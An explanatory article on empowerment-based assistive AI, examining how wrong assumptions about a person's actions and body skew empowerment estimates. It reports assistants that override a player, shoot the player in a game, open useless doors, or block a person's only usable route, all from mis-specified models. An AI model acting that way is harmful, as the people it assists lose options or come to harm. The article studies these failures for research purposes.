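# Wrong assumptions about a person's actions and body when estimating their empowerment

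## How an assistant computes a person's empowerment

Most assistive robots and programs watch a person, infer their goal and then help with it. Others work without inferring a goal. They estimate the person's empowerment, which is how much the person could bring about from their current situation, and then act to raise it or keep it from falling. Empowerment is measured in bits, and in simple environments it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can reach.

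*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces its method with the example of a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but only if it knew they were going there. It could instead move the objects and let the person walk. The paper then simulates a similar case on a grid, where a person heads for a goal and blocks too heavy for them to move stand in the way. The assistant can push a block into any adjacent open cell. It knows where the person and the blocks are but not where the goal is, and it favours moves that leave the person able to reach more places.

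With the person in the middle of the grid and a block on every side, the empowerment assistant got them to the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. A rival assistant guessed the goal from two candidates. When the true goal was one of the two, it also succeeded every time and needed only 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was not among them, its success rate fell to 55%, and when it treated every cell as a possible goal, the rate fell to 50%. In the failed trials, the rival had placed a block on the true goal, and the person stood next to it and waited, which gave the rival no further evidence about the goal. Du and colleagues conclude that guessing is better when the list of goals is short and correct. The empowerment assistant is slower in that case, but it does not depend on a list.

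They also describe a robot that operates four doors. Opening doors B and C raises the person's empowerment. Opening A or D as well adds nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. To calculate this correctly, the assistant has to know how wide the person is.

### Acting, sensing and channel capacity

The measure is based on a loop in which a person senses something and acts, the action changes the world, and the person senses part of that change. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats the part of the loop from action to later sensation as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the signal sent, the world carries it, and what the agent senses some steps later is the signal received.

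Information theory has two measures for such a line. Mutual information is the average amount of information, in bits, that the received signal gives about the sent one. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input could produce, so it depends only on the line itself. For example, a person might have two buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. If they press both equally often, the lamps show which button they pressed, and the mutual information is one bit. If they only ever press the left button, it is zero, because the button is already known without looking at the lamps. The capacity is one bit in both cases because the wiring is the same. It would be zero if both buttons lit the same lamp, and about half a bit if each button lit the wrong lamp 11% of the time.

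Empowerment is this capacity with sequences of actions as the input. For a person in state $s$,

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T\mid s)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\,S_T\mid s)$$

where $A_1,\dots,A_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state at the end of it. $T$ is the horizon, the distance ahead at which the assistant looks for outcomes. The maximum runs over every probability distribution on the sequences. The mutual information is a difference of two uncertainties,

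$$I = H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid A_1,\dots,A_T,\,s)$$

with $H$ for entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure an onlooker would be about the end state before learning what the person did, and the second is how unsure they would remain afterwards. So the score is high when the person could end up in many different states and their actions settle which. In this form the person picks the whole sequence beforehand and runs it blind. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a more generous version, in which each action may respond to what has happened so far and the whole path counts, including the steps before the end.

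If every action has exactly one result, the formula becomes a count. Whoever knows the actions then knows the end state, so the second term is zero. What is left is to make the end state as uncertain as possible, and entropy is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely. $N$ equally likely states have an entropy of $\log_2 N$, which gives

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of distinguishable states that the person can reach in $T$ steps. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the idea's first years, set out this derivation. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) has the same result for any finite feature of the future that the actions determine: the capacity is the logarithm of the number of values the agent can make it take. Doubling the outcomes adds one bit.

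When the results of actions are random, counting outcomes no longer works, and the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a probability distribution over action sequences and, in each round, shifts probability towards the sequences whose results differ most from the average result. The estimate rises towards the capacity, and the program stops when another round barely changes it.

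Either way, the amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the sequences. Someone with five possible moves has almost ten million sequences of length ten. Du and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 trajectories on their grid and counted the distinct end states. In a simulated lunar lander, position is continuous, so counting end states means little. There they ran ten random trajectories from each state and added the variance of the final positions to the assistant's reward as a bonus. Twenty people played the game and landed successfully 33% of the time with an assistant trained this way, against 17% with one trained without the bonus. This is good evidence that the bonus helps, but weaker evidence about empowerment itself, because noise also increases the variance. Du and colleagues say that the shortcut assumes noise of the same size everywhere. When the bonus was weighted too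 heavily, the assistant overrode the player and hovered.

### A small grid, worked through

In Klyubin and colleagues' first example, an agent on an endless grid can step left, right, forward or back, or stay put. It can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many end in the same cell. Forward then left ends in the same cell as left then forward, and five sequences end where they began. The agent can therefore reach only 13 cells in two steps, and its empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells.

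Suppose a person is in the corner of a large grid, with a heavy block on each of the two neighbouring cells. They can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If an assistant pushes one block a cell further along the wall, the person can be in either of two cells after one step, which is one bit. The assistant could instead push the block away from the wall, into the cell diagonal to the person's corner. The two moves score the same for horizons of one, two or three steps. At four steps, the first leaves nine cells in reach (3.17 bits) and the second leaves eight (3 bits), so an assistant that looks four steps ahead prefers the first, without having been told where the person wants to go.

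Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive, as Klyubin and colleagues show by adding a box to the endless grid. The agent always has the same five moves. Far from the box, it can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. An immovable box lowers this slightly for a nearby agent, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the end states then differ in the box's position as well as the agent's. But if the agent cannot sense the box, its empowerment next to a pushable one is 5.93 bits, the same as with no box.

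### From an agent's own options to someone else's

Empowerment was first proposed for purposes other than assistance. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a general-purpose drive that an animal or a robot could use to choose between situations when it had no particular task. They saw sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank, money in the bank and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player) as cases of having more options. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The agent computed its own empowerment, from its own actuators to its own sensors.

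In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does if the feel of the moving hand counts, but not if all that counts is which page lies open. They count whatever the agent itself perceives, which gives a clear answer as long as the agent is also the one computing its empowerment. Even then, according to the 2013 survey, the agent computes only an approximation, because it works from its model of the world, and a poor model skews the value. The actual value depends on the world and on the agent's embodiment, meaning the body through which it acts and senses.

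In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed an alternative to Asimov's fictional laws (protect humans, obey them, preserve yourself) that doesn't require a robot to understand words like "harm". They replaced the first law with human empowerment. The formula is the same, but it uses the human's actions and senses, and the robot chooses its own actions to increase the human's empowerment. The robot's behaviour is now part of what links the human's actions to what the human senses. In the simplest scheme, the robot predicts the state each of its available actions would lead to, computes the human's empowerment there, and takes the action with the highest result.

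Salge and Polani give the example of a room with a laser across it. The laser stops the human but doesn't harm the robot, which can block the beam with its body. They mapped the human's empowerment for every position the robot could take. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the human could then walk past. It was low when the robot was right beside the human and in the way, and it didn't vary with the robot's position when the robot was too far away to affect the human. The robot had an incentive to move towards the beam only when the human was close enough to cross. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge said this incentive grew stronger as the human came nearer, as if the human were signalling a wish to get through.

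This was a proof of principle in a very small simulated world. Salge and Polani caution that a robot needs an adequate model of cause and effect to compute the human's empowerment. It also has to distinguish the human from their surroundings and know which actions are possible for them, how they perceive the world and what they can do with their actuators. Salge and Polani call this "not a trivial problem" and would accept "plausible, if strongly abstracted" models of human perception and action. In the laser simulation, the human could sense only their own position.

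A robot estimating its own empowerment can try its motors and see what happens, but it can't do the same with a person's arm. Later systems have mostly just assumed they know what the person can do. The grid assistant of Du and colleagues, for example, assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists as a main limitation that the assistant needs access to the human's actions, which may be hard to observe in practice. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and Tuyls, 2025) still uses a version of this approach to train language models that help programmers. It reports that a simulated programmer's success rate on hard coding problems rose by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained baseline.

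Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to the measure itself, saying that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. This objection would stand even if the assistant knew the person perfectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of it by showing that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over things that matter to none of the person's possible goals over an interface that lets them attain every goal they might hold. The assistant can therefore calculate empowerment correctly and still fail to give useful help. The factual errors that concern Salge and Polani are an additional problem.

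### What the assistant has to supply

To put a number on a person's options, an assistant needs four inputs, and the formula provides none of them:

- the action repertoire, the set of actions the person can in fact take in a given state (what the assistant's model gives them is only an assumed repertoire)
- a forward model, which gives the state that follows from each action in each state
- what the person can perceive, and so which end states count as different
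- the horizon

Salge and Polani present it as a strength that the method has almost no parameters, with the horizon as the only one in the discrete case. They then concede that the selection of sensors and actuators is a "less obvious" parameter. A robot's hardware largely determines that selection when the robot reasons about itself, but somebody has to choose which sensors and actuators to assume when it reasons about a person.

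The number of actions an assistant assumes a person can take limits how much empowerment it can attribute to them. With $|A|$ actions available at each of $T$ steps, empowerment cannot exceed $T\log_2|A|$ bits, so doubling the number of actions raises the limit by $T$ bits. The estimate itself rises only if the forward model predicts that the extra actions lead somewhere new. Heitzig and Potham let the set of human actions vary from state to state, as it does for anyone who can climb a kerb but not a staircase.

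In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Salge described a forward model that went wrong. His team had built a computer-game companion that looked after the player's empowerment as well as its own. If the player had ten health points, the companion did nothing about the loss of the first eight or nine, and it sometimes even shot the player. In the model, a player with one point left could do everything that a player with ten could, so the loss removed no options within the few steps that the companion looked ahead. The team fixed this by modelling injury as a loss of ability. Salge thought a longer horizon could also have fixed it.

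The "max" in the formula also assumes, as Salge, Glackin and Polani state explicitly, that the controller is free to act and not bound by any behaviour strategy. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining that someone has removed the agent's controller and is studying the "empty shell", the body that remains. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say they use the maximising behaviour to score the state, not to model what the human will do. An example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows why it makes sense to set actual behaviour aside. Two agents are in locked rooms, and one of them has a key. The agent with the key has more options, even if it never leaves.

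The same assumption fits people poorly. On the open grid, someone who chose among the 25 two-step sequences with equal frequency would convey 3.54 bits through their position, slightly less than the 3.70 bits the formula gives. Someone who always walked straight ahead would convey none, but the formula would still give 3.70. Some later work therefore uses effective empowerment, the information a person's actions carry given how they actually behave. The standard measure doesn't account for habit, effort or whether the person knows an option exists, a criticism Heitzig and Potham make under the name of bounded rationality. If the model lists an action and the forward model gives it a distinct result, that result counts in full, even if the person's body could never perform the action.

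## When a wrong action repertoire leads to the wrong help

An assistant can get a person's action repertoire wrong by including actions they can't perform or leaving out actions they can. The assistant uses its empowerment estimates to compare its own possible next actions, so either mistake matters only if it changes the result of that comparison.

### Why extra actions never lower the estimate

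Let $R$ be a person's true repertoire, and let $R'$ contain all of $R$ plus some other actions. The horizon, the person's senses and the results of the actions in $R$ stay the same. Write $R^T$ for the sequences of $T$ actions from $R$, and $P(R^T)$ for all the probability distributions over them. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_{R}(s)=\max_{p\in P(R^T)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;S_T\mid s)\;\le\;\max_{p\in P(R'^T)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;S_T\mid s)=\mathcal{E}_{R'}(s)$$

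Any way of choosing among sequences from $R$ is also a way of choosing among sequences from $R'$, one that gives probability zero to every sequence containing a new action. Those sequences affect neither of the two entropies, so the information conveyed is the same in both cases. The maximum on the right is therefore taken over all the options on the left and more, so it can't be lower. This holds for noisy actions too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a person's actual behaviour never conveys more information than their empowerment, because that behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximum.

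Engineers meet this inequality when they deliberately limit the signals a transmitter may send in order to simplify it. Egger, Bitar and colleagues (2024) study how much capacity this loses in *Capacity-Maximizing Input Symbol Selection for Discrete Memoryless Channels*. They prove that removing an input loses no capacity if its results are a random mixture of the results of the other inputs. Someone who can walk left or right, for example, gains no empowerment from a slide that takes them left or right at random.

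Egger and colleagues show that capacity doesn't follow the usual rule of diminishing returns, so an action can also add more to a large repertoire than to a small one. The same thing happens over several steps with a latched gate. If only the person's position counts, neither "lift the latch" nor "push the gate" adds anything without the other, but together they add every place beyond the gate. A single wrongly assumed action can therefore have no effect on the empowerment estimate in one place and change it by several bits in another.

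The proof relies on taking a maximum, which some measures used for assistance don't do. Effective empowerment, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, takes the person's behaviour as given. Suppose a designer models someone as choosing evenly among four actions that lead to four different places, which gives 2 bits. If the designer adds four more actions that all lead to the first place, and still models the person as choosing evenly, the figure drops to 1.55 bits. The variance bonus that Du and colleagues used in their lunar lander can also fall. For someone who steps one cell left or right at random, the variance of the final position is 1. Adding standing still as an equally likely option lowers the variance to 0.67, although empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58.

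The measure of power that Heitzig and Potham propose in place of channel capacity can also fall as options are added, because it allows for people choosing badly when they have many options. For a fairly error-prone person (a rationality setting of 2, with their preferred weight on reliable choices), their formula gives an ideal number of about six options. With any of these measures, an assistant that assumes a person has too many abilities may produce too low an estimate. The rest of this section covers the standard measure, where the direction of the error is certain.

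### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Let $\mathcal{E}_i$ be the person's true empowerment if the assistant makes choice $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the error in the assistant's estimate. The assistant compares the sums $\mathcal{E}_i+\delta_i$ and takes the highest. If the error is the same for every choice, it drops out and the assistant picks what it would have picked with perfect knowledge. If choice B is truly better than choice A, the assistant still picks A whenever

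$$\delta_A-\delta_B>\mathcal{E}_B-\mathcal{E}_A$$

So an error can be very large and do no damage, and a small one can reverse a close decision.

Some errors change every empowerment estimate by the same number of bits. Suppose a robot assumes that a person can switch a lamp on or off wherever they are, when in fact they can't work the switch. Every end state in the model then comes in two versions, lamp on and lamp off, which doubles every count and adds exactly one bit to every estimate. This doesn't change which action has the highest estimate, so the robot still chooses the right one.

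Counting a constant number of extra places can do more harm. Suppose the robot always counts 20 places that the person can't get to. (The numbers here, and those for doors, gates and crates below, are invented.) It still correctly ranks two choices whose results are certain, because adding 20 to both counts doesn't change which is larger. But the difference in bits shrinks. A door that takes the person from 4 places to 6 is worth 0.58 bits, but the robot counts a change from 24 to 26, which is worth only 0.12 bits. Du and colleagues define the assistant's reward as the ordinary task reward plus a weight times the person's empowerment. If opening the door carries an effort penalty equivalent to 0.3 bits, the robot leaves it shut.

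The ranking itself can fail when the results of the robot's actions are uncertain. Salge and Polani have the robot average the human's empowerment over the states an action might lead to. Suppose one action leaves the person able to reach 6 places for certain, and another leaves them able to reach either 2 or 16, each with a probability of one half. The true scores are 2.58 bits and 2.5 bits, so the robot should choose the certain action. If it wrongly counts 20 extra places in every outcome, the scores become 4.70 and 4.81, and it chooses the uncertain one. Losing an option is serious when a person has very few, and the extra places hide how few they have.

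### A door the person can't get through

The clearest reversals come from errors that affect one choice but not another. In the picture by Du and colleagues, for example, door A is too small for the person. They give no numbers for it, so the ones here are invented, and this version includes only two of the four doors. The person can reach 4 places now. The robot can open one door, either A, which is narrow and has 8 more places behind it, or B, which is wide and has 2 more. A robot that ignores the person's body size gets the following scores.

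| Door opened | Places in the robot's model | Estimated empowerment | Places in fact | True empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow A | 12 | 3.58 bits | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| Wide B | 6 | 2.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The robot opens A, which leaves the person where they would have been without a robot. It overestimates A by 1.58 bits and makes no error for B, and this outweighs B's real advantage of 0.58 bits. The result depends on how many places are behind A. With one, the robot would choose correctly despite its mistake, with two it would rate the doors equally, and with three or more it opens the useless door. The mistake also matters more because the robot can open only one door. With enough time, it would open A and then B, and the mistake would only delay the person.

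The robot's estimate stays at 3.58 bits because nothing that happens next corrects it. Empowerment measures what the person could do, whether or not they do it, so if they never go through door A, the robot can't tell whether they are unable to or have no interest in what is behind it.

Heitzig and Potham anticipate actions that "only seem to be empowering", and give model error as one of the causes. As a precaution, their robot chooses at random, with probabilities that favour high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. The probability of an action is proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is its score in bits and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the robot maximises. They apply this to their own measure, but the same formula can be used for the two doors. At $\beta_r=1$ the weights are 12 and 6, so the robot opens door A, the useless one, two times out of three. At $\beta_r=2$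 it does so four times out of five. Random choice limits the damage from errors of every kind, but it can't make the robot favour the other door here. However low $\beta_r$ is set, the probability of opening door A never drops below one half, because the robot still scores A higher. Random choice also causes mistakes when the model is right, since with the true scores and $\beta_r=1$ the robot would open door A 40% of the time.

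One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires that adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining leaves their measured power unchanged. This protects the measure against long lists of impossible goals, but not against errors in the robot's model of the person, because the robot uses that model to work out the chance. In the model of a robot that ignores body size, the person walks through door A every time. Heitzig and Potham list "wishful thinking" in the model of human behaviour among the faults that independent testers should look for.

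An accurate repertoire wouldn't prevent every reversal of this kind, as a proof about interfaces by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues implies. In their example, the person has four possible goals and three steps. The robot can either leave the goals open or block them and give the person a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have eight options at each of three steps, or 9 bits. With the goals open, they can reach any one of the four at any step, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. The robot therefore provides the board. If the person couldn't flip the switches, a robot that assumed they could would still calculate 9 bits, but the true figure would be zero.

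### Help that never comes

An overestimate can also make an assistant do too little. Suppose a gate with a stiff latch has four places on the person's side and four on the other. The person can't lift the latch, so they have 2 bits of empowerment, and they would have 3 if the robot lifted it for them. But the robot assumes they can lift it themselves. In its model they can already reach all eight places, so lifting the latch for them appears to achieve nothing, except perhaps to save them a step.

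If the robot has anything else to do, it does that instead of lifting the latch. Suppose it could move a stool that blocks one more place on the person's side. In the model, this takes the person from eight places to nine, a gain of 0.17 bits, so the robot moves the stool. The person actually goes from four places to five, a gain of 0.32 bits, whereas lifting the latch would have added a full bit.

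The narrow door and the latch involve the same kind of mistake, an ability that the person doesn't have. What differs is when the assumed ability starts to count. The estimated gain from helping is the true gain plus the error after the help, minus the error before it:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{after}}-\hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{before}}=(\mathcal{E}_{\text{after}}-\mathcal{E}_{\text{before}})+(\delta_{\text{after}}-\delta_{\text{before}})$$

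The error inflates the gain from opening the narrow door because the model includes the places behind it only after the robot has opened it, whereas the places behind the gate are included from the start, so the error hides a real gain. In Salge and Polani's laser simulation, if the model had wrongly let the human step over the beam, blocking it would have had no value and the robot would have had no reason to go there.

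This failure is probably harder to notice than the other. An observer can see a robot open a door that nobody uses, but a robot that leaves a latch alone looks the same as one with nothing to do.

### Abilities the assistant leaves out

Leaving out a real action can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, by the inequality at the start of this section. Suppose the person does fit through door A, but the robot assumes that they don't. It scores A at 2 bits and B at 2.58, so it opens B. The person ends up with 2.58 bits instead of 3.58. This loss of 1 bit is larger than the 0.58 bits they would lose if the robot wrongly assumed that they could fit through A. Assuming that people are less able than they seem therefore isn't always the cautious choice for designers.

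Underestimates also lead to unnecessary help. If the person can lift the latch but the robot assumes they can't, the robot calculates a gain of one bit from lifting the latch for them, and may prioritize this over something they need. The table compares the four cases.

| What the robot gets wrong | Estimated gain | True gain | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the person fits through A; they don't | 1.58 bits | 0 | Opens a useless door |
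| Assumes the person can lift the latch; they can't | 0 | 1 bit | Leaves the gate shut |
| Assumes the person doesn't fit through A; they do | 0 | 1.58 bits | Leaves a useful door shut |
| Assumes the person can't lift the latch; they can | 1 bit | 0 | Does what they could do themselves |

Many actions can be left out of a person's assumed repertoire without harm. Egger and colleagues derive an upper limit on the capacity a channel loses when some of its inputs are removed. The limit shrinks as the results of the removed inputs come closer to a mixture of the results of the remaining ones. Egger and colleagues also cite a standard theorem that a channel can reach its full capacity with no more inputs than it has distinguishable outputs. An assistant can therefore leave out most of the ways a person might move their fingers, as long as the actions it keeps lead to the same outcomes.

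Whether a missing action changes the estimate depends on the situation, though. If someone can push a door open with a hand or a shoulder, leaving the shoulder out of the model doesn't lower their estimated empowerment. But when they are carrying a tray, they can only use the shoulder, and a model that includes only the hand treats the whole next room as out of reach. In the extreme case, the model gives the person no effective actions. Their estimated empowerment is then zero whatever the assistant does, so the goal of raising it gives the assistant no guidance.

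### A penalty for taking options away

Not every assistant exists to widen a person's options. A cleaning robot has a job of its own, and its designers may only want it to avoid narrowing anyone's options while it works. They can subtract a penalty from its reward:

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ \hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{before}}-\hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{after}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty against the job. The robot pays if the person's estimated empowerment falls, and gets nothing if it rises.

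The form comes from work on side effects, meaning the incidental damage an agent does while pursuing a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of penalties that compare the current state with a baseline, and calls the version with the maximum a "truncated difference". It also shows that using the starting state as the baseline can backfire. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. An empowerment penalty with that baseline has the same weakness, because people often give up options on purpose, such as when they use up the last of the flour. The paper's solution is to compare the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had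 done nothing in the latest step, and "before" is best read that way here. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses a related difference, between a person's effective empowerment with a reference assistant and with the trained one, but only to measure harm after training.

Both kinds of error carry over to the penalty. Return to the two doors, with A too narrow for the person, and suppose that both are open and the robot has to leave a crate in front of one of them. In the robot's model, the person can reach 14 places. Blocking A would leave 6 and lower their empowerment by 1.22 bits, while blocking B would leave 12 and lower it by 0.22 bits. In fact the person can reach only 6 places, all on their own side or behind B, so blocking A would not lower their empowerment at all, while blocking B lowers it by 0.58 bits. The robot therefore blocks the person's only usable door to keep open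 one they can't get through. If it could avoid blocking either door by taking a long detour, it might do that instead, and do its work less well without benefiting anyone.

The robot incurs no penalty for removing an option that its model of the person leaves out. Suppose the person can reach six places on the ground floor and six more up a short flight of steps, which they climb with the help of a rail, but the robot's model assumes they can't climb. If the robot parks its cart at the foot of the steps, the person loses half their places, or one bit of empowerment, but in the model they have six places both before and after. The penalty is therefore zero, and any advantage, such as a slightly shorter route, is enough to make the robot park there.

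Raising $\beta$ doesn't solve this. It makes the robot put more weight on options the person can't use, and still puts no weight on losing options the estimate leaves out. If the penalty covers several people, each person's estimate has its own errors.

Giving the person every action imaginable can make a robot underestimate the harm it does them. Any single estimate of their empowerment can then only be too high, which would be safe if the penalty depended on one estimate. But the penalty depends on the difference between two, and a larger repertoire can shrink that difference. In the crate example, the eight imaginary places behind A cut the apparent loss from blocking B from 0.58 bits to 0.22. A robot can also offset a real loss with an imaginary gain. If door B is open and the robot shuts it and opens A, the number of places the person can reach rises from 6 to 12 in the robot's model,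 so the robot incurs no penalty, but the real number falls from 6 to 4. Or, if the model wrongly assumes that the person can step over the crate, the robot can put the crate in front of B and calculate no loss.

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, avoids some of this. It averages, over all states, the reduction in how easily the agent can reach each one. They define it for the agent's own reach, but a designer could apply the same form to the person's. If the robot then shuts B and opens A in a layout of 14 places, the penalty for the 2 lost places is 2/14, however many places the robot's model wrongly counts as reachable through A. But the robot is also penalized when it takes away two places and gives the person eight that they can really use. The measure still depends on the robot's model of the person, too. If that model wrongly treats a place upstairs as unreachable,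 the penalty doesn't increase when the robot parks its cart where it cuts the person off from that place.

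## Giving the person the assistant's own actions

A designer who needs a set of actions for a person can copy the assistant's. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, point out that estimating another agent's empowerment requires access to that agent's set of actions and to a simulator of its environment. Sometimes the designer copies the assistant's actions because everything runs in one simulator. In a typical grid simulation, every agent has the same list of moves (up, down, left, right, stay), so the designer uses that list for the person too. In other systems, the person and the assistant operate the same machine, which has only one set of buttons. The copying is harder to notice in agents that model others by imagining themselves in the other's place, because they implicitly assume the other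 has their own abilities.

Copying the assistant's actions onto the person does no harm when both have the same abilities, as two identical pieces on a grid do. With people, it can overstate some abilities and miss others. A strong wheeled robot that copies its actions onto a person will assume they can lift a fridge but can't climb stairs.

### Two bodies, no ready-made match

Researchers who study imitation met this difficulty first. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, observe that nobody can call one agent's behaviour a copy of another's without a mapping between the two. For two animals of the same species, age and sex, the mapping looks obvious: left arm to left arm, tail to tail. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, show that such matching soon fails when bodies differ. The movements of two arms with different numbers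 of joints have no simple one-to-one match. Dolphins that imitate their trainers use the tail where the trainer uses legs. A robot might copy someone's arm-waving by matching the angles at shoulder and elbow, but that mapping would not cover legs, which the robot may not have.

They also state the problem formally. Let $\Phi$ be a set of pairs of states, one from each agent, that count as corresponding, and let $\Psi$ be a set of pairs of action sequences that count as corresponding. The pairing is a proper correspondence if

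$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (s,t)\in\Psi \quad\Rightarrow\quad (xs,\,yt)\in\Phi$$

where $xs$ is the state the first agent reaches from $x$ by carrying out $s$. In words, two agents that start in corresponding states and take corresponding actions must end in corresponding states.

A designer who gives the person the assistant's set of actions assumes that this condition holds when each of the person's actions is matched with the assistant's action of the same name. The condition fails for the stiff latch from the previous section. The robot and the person can stand in the same spot and both "lift the latch", but the gate opens for only one of them.

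Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, studied the problem with chess pieces, agents with very simple and very different bodies. One piece wanders over an otherwise empty board, and another, which moves by different rules, tries to follow the same path. The paper treats identical bodies as a special case and notes that bodies differ even within a species, as people do in height.

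An assistant that assumes a person has its own actions can underestimate how much its help changes their empowerment. Suppose an assistant moves like a chess queen and assumes that the bishop it is helping does too. From a central square of an empty board, a queen has 27 possible moves and a bishop has 13, so the assistant counts 14 straight moves that the bishop can't make. This surplus is the same on every square, which shrinks the differences in bits between squares. Carrying the bishop from a corner to the centre adds 0.89 bits to its empowerment, but the assistant calculates 0.36.

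A knight in the centre can't reach any of the queen's 27 squares in one move, and the copied repertoire omits all 8 squares it can reach. Moving from the corner to the centre raises the knight's available moves from two to eight, a gain of 2 bits, but the assistant again calculates a gain of 0.36 bits. Neither repertoire contains the other, so we can't use the rule that extra actions never lower the estimate to predict the direction of the error.

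Engineers who build robots that learn by imitation have learned not to copy actions directly from one body to another. The simplest way to learn from a demonstrator is to record which action they took in each state and do the same. According to *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020), this fails unless the two bodies are alike, and the arms in that work differ only because the researchers locked some of the joints. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) describes a system that ignores the demonstrator's actions and learns only from the resulting states, because in a different body the same actions "may no longer produce similar physical effects". *DIRIGENt* (2025), on robots that imitate human demonstrations, still discusses ways around this problem, such as altering a recording of a person to look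 like one of a robot.

A robot that imitates a person can wrongly assume that its own body can perform the person's actions. An assistant makes the reverse mistake when it estimates a person's empowerment as if the person could perform the assistant's actions. This mistake is harder to notice because nobody carries out the actions in an empowerment estimate, whereas an imitating robot visibly fails if its arm can't reach a cup. The assistant also needs to know more than the robot, because it has to predict the result of everything the person could do, not just match one demonstration.

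### Agents that put themselves in another's place

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built game-playing agents that infer another player's hidden goal by finding the goal that would have led the agents themselves to make the same moves. Each agent has a neural network that takes in the game state, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal, and gives a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the guessed goal to make the other player's actual move more likely.

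The network can only output the agent's own actions, so the method needs the other player to choose from the same list, as the players did in all three test games. The agents identified the other's goal correctly in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes, and they did better than agents without an explicit guess at the goal. Their lead was smaller in a game where one player has to stand on a switch to let the other through a door. Raileanu and colleagues explain that an agent can use itself as the model there only once it has learned both jobs. But either player could do either job, so even in this game the players differed in role but not in ability. The researchers leave agents with different action spaces to future work, along with any departure from the assumption that the other player is "just like the self".

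Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, use a similar idea to make a robot considerate. The robot learns how much future reward to expect from each of its actions. It then constructs an imagined state in which it has swapped places with the other agent, and uses the value of its own best action there as the other agent's value. It acts on an average of this value and its own, weighted by a "selfishness" setting.

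In one experiment, the robot shares a grid with a cat. Both have the same five moves, and when they collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also took longer to learn how to survive, because a harmed cat leaves the grid and is no longer a danger. In the other experiment, a robot and a human collect batteries, and each battery is worth less to its collector than the previous one they picked up. Their rewards were most equal when the robot gave itself and the human the same weight.

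The robot values the cat's position by the best action the robot itself could take there, which assumes that the cat has the robot's moves. On this grid that assumption happens to be right, but the cat walks at random, so it doesn't use the moves as the robot would. Bussmann and colleagues discuss agents that differ from the self, but mainly in what they find rewarding. For example, a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat doesn't, and two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They also suggest letting the other agent signal when something very bad has happened to it. That could correct a wrong assumption about harm, but an agent wouldn't send such a signal about an option it never had.

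Neither group measured empowerment. If an assistant estimated a person's empowerment by imagining itself in their place, it would count the outcomes it could bring about from where the person is standing. This is the same count it would get by assuming the person can take the same actions it can.

### A grid where only the assistant can move the blocks

Du and colleagues avoided this mistake in their first experiment in Assistance via Empowerment. On their grid, only the assistant can move the blocks, and it assumes the person can only walk. To compute empowerment, it counts the different arrangements of person and blocks that can result.

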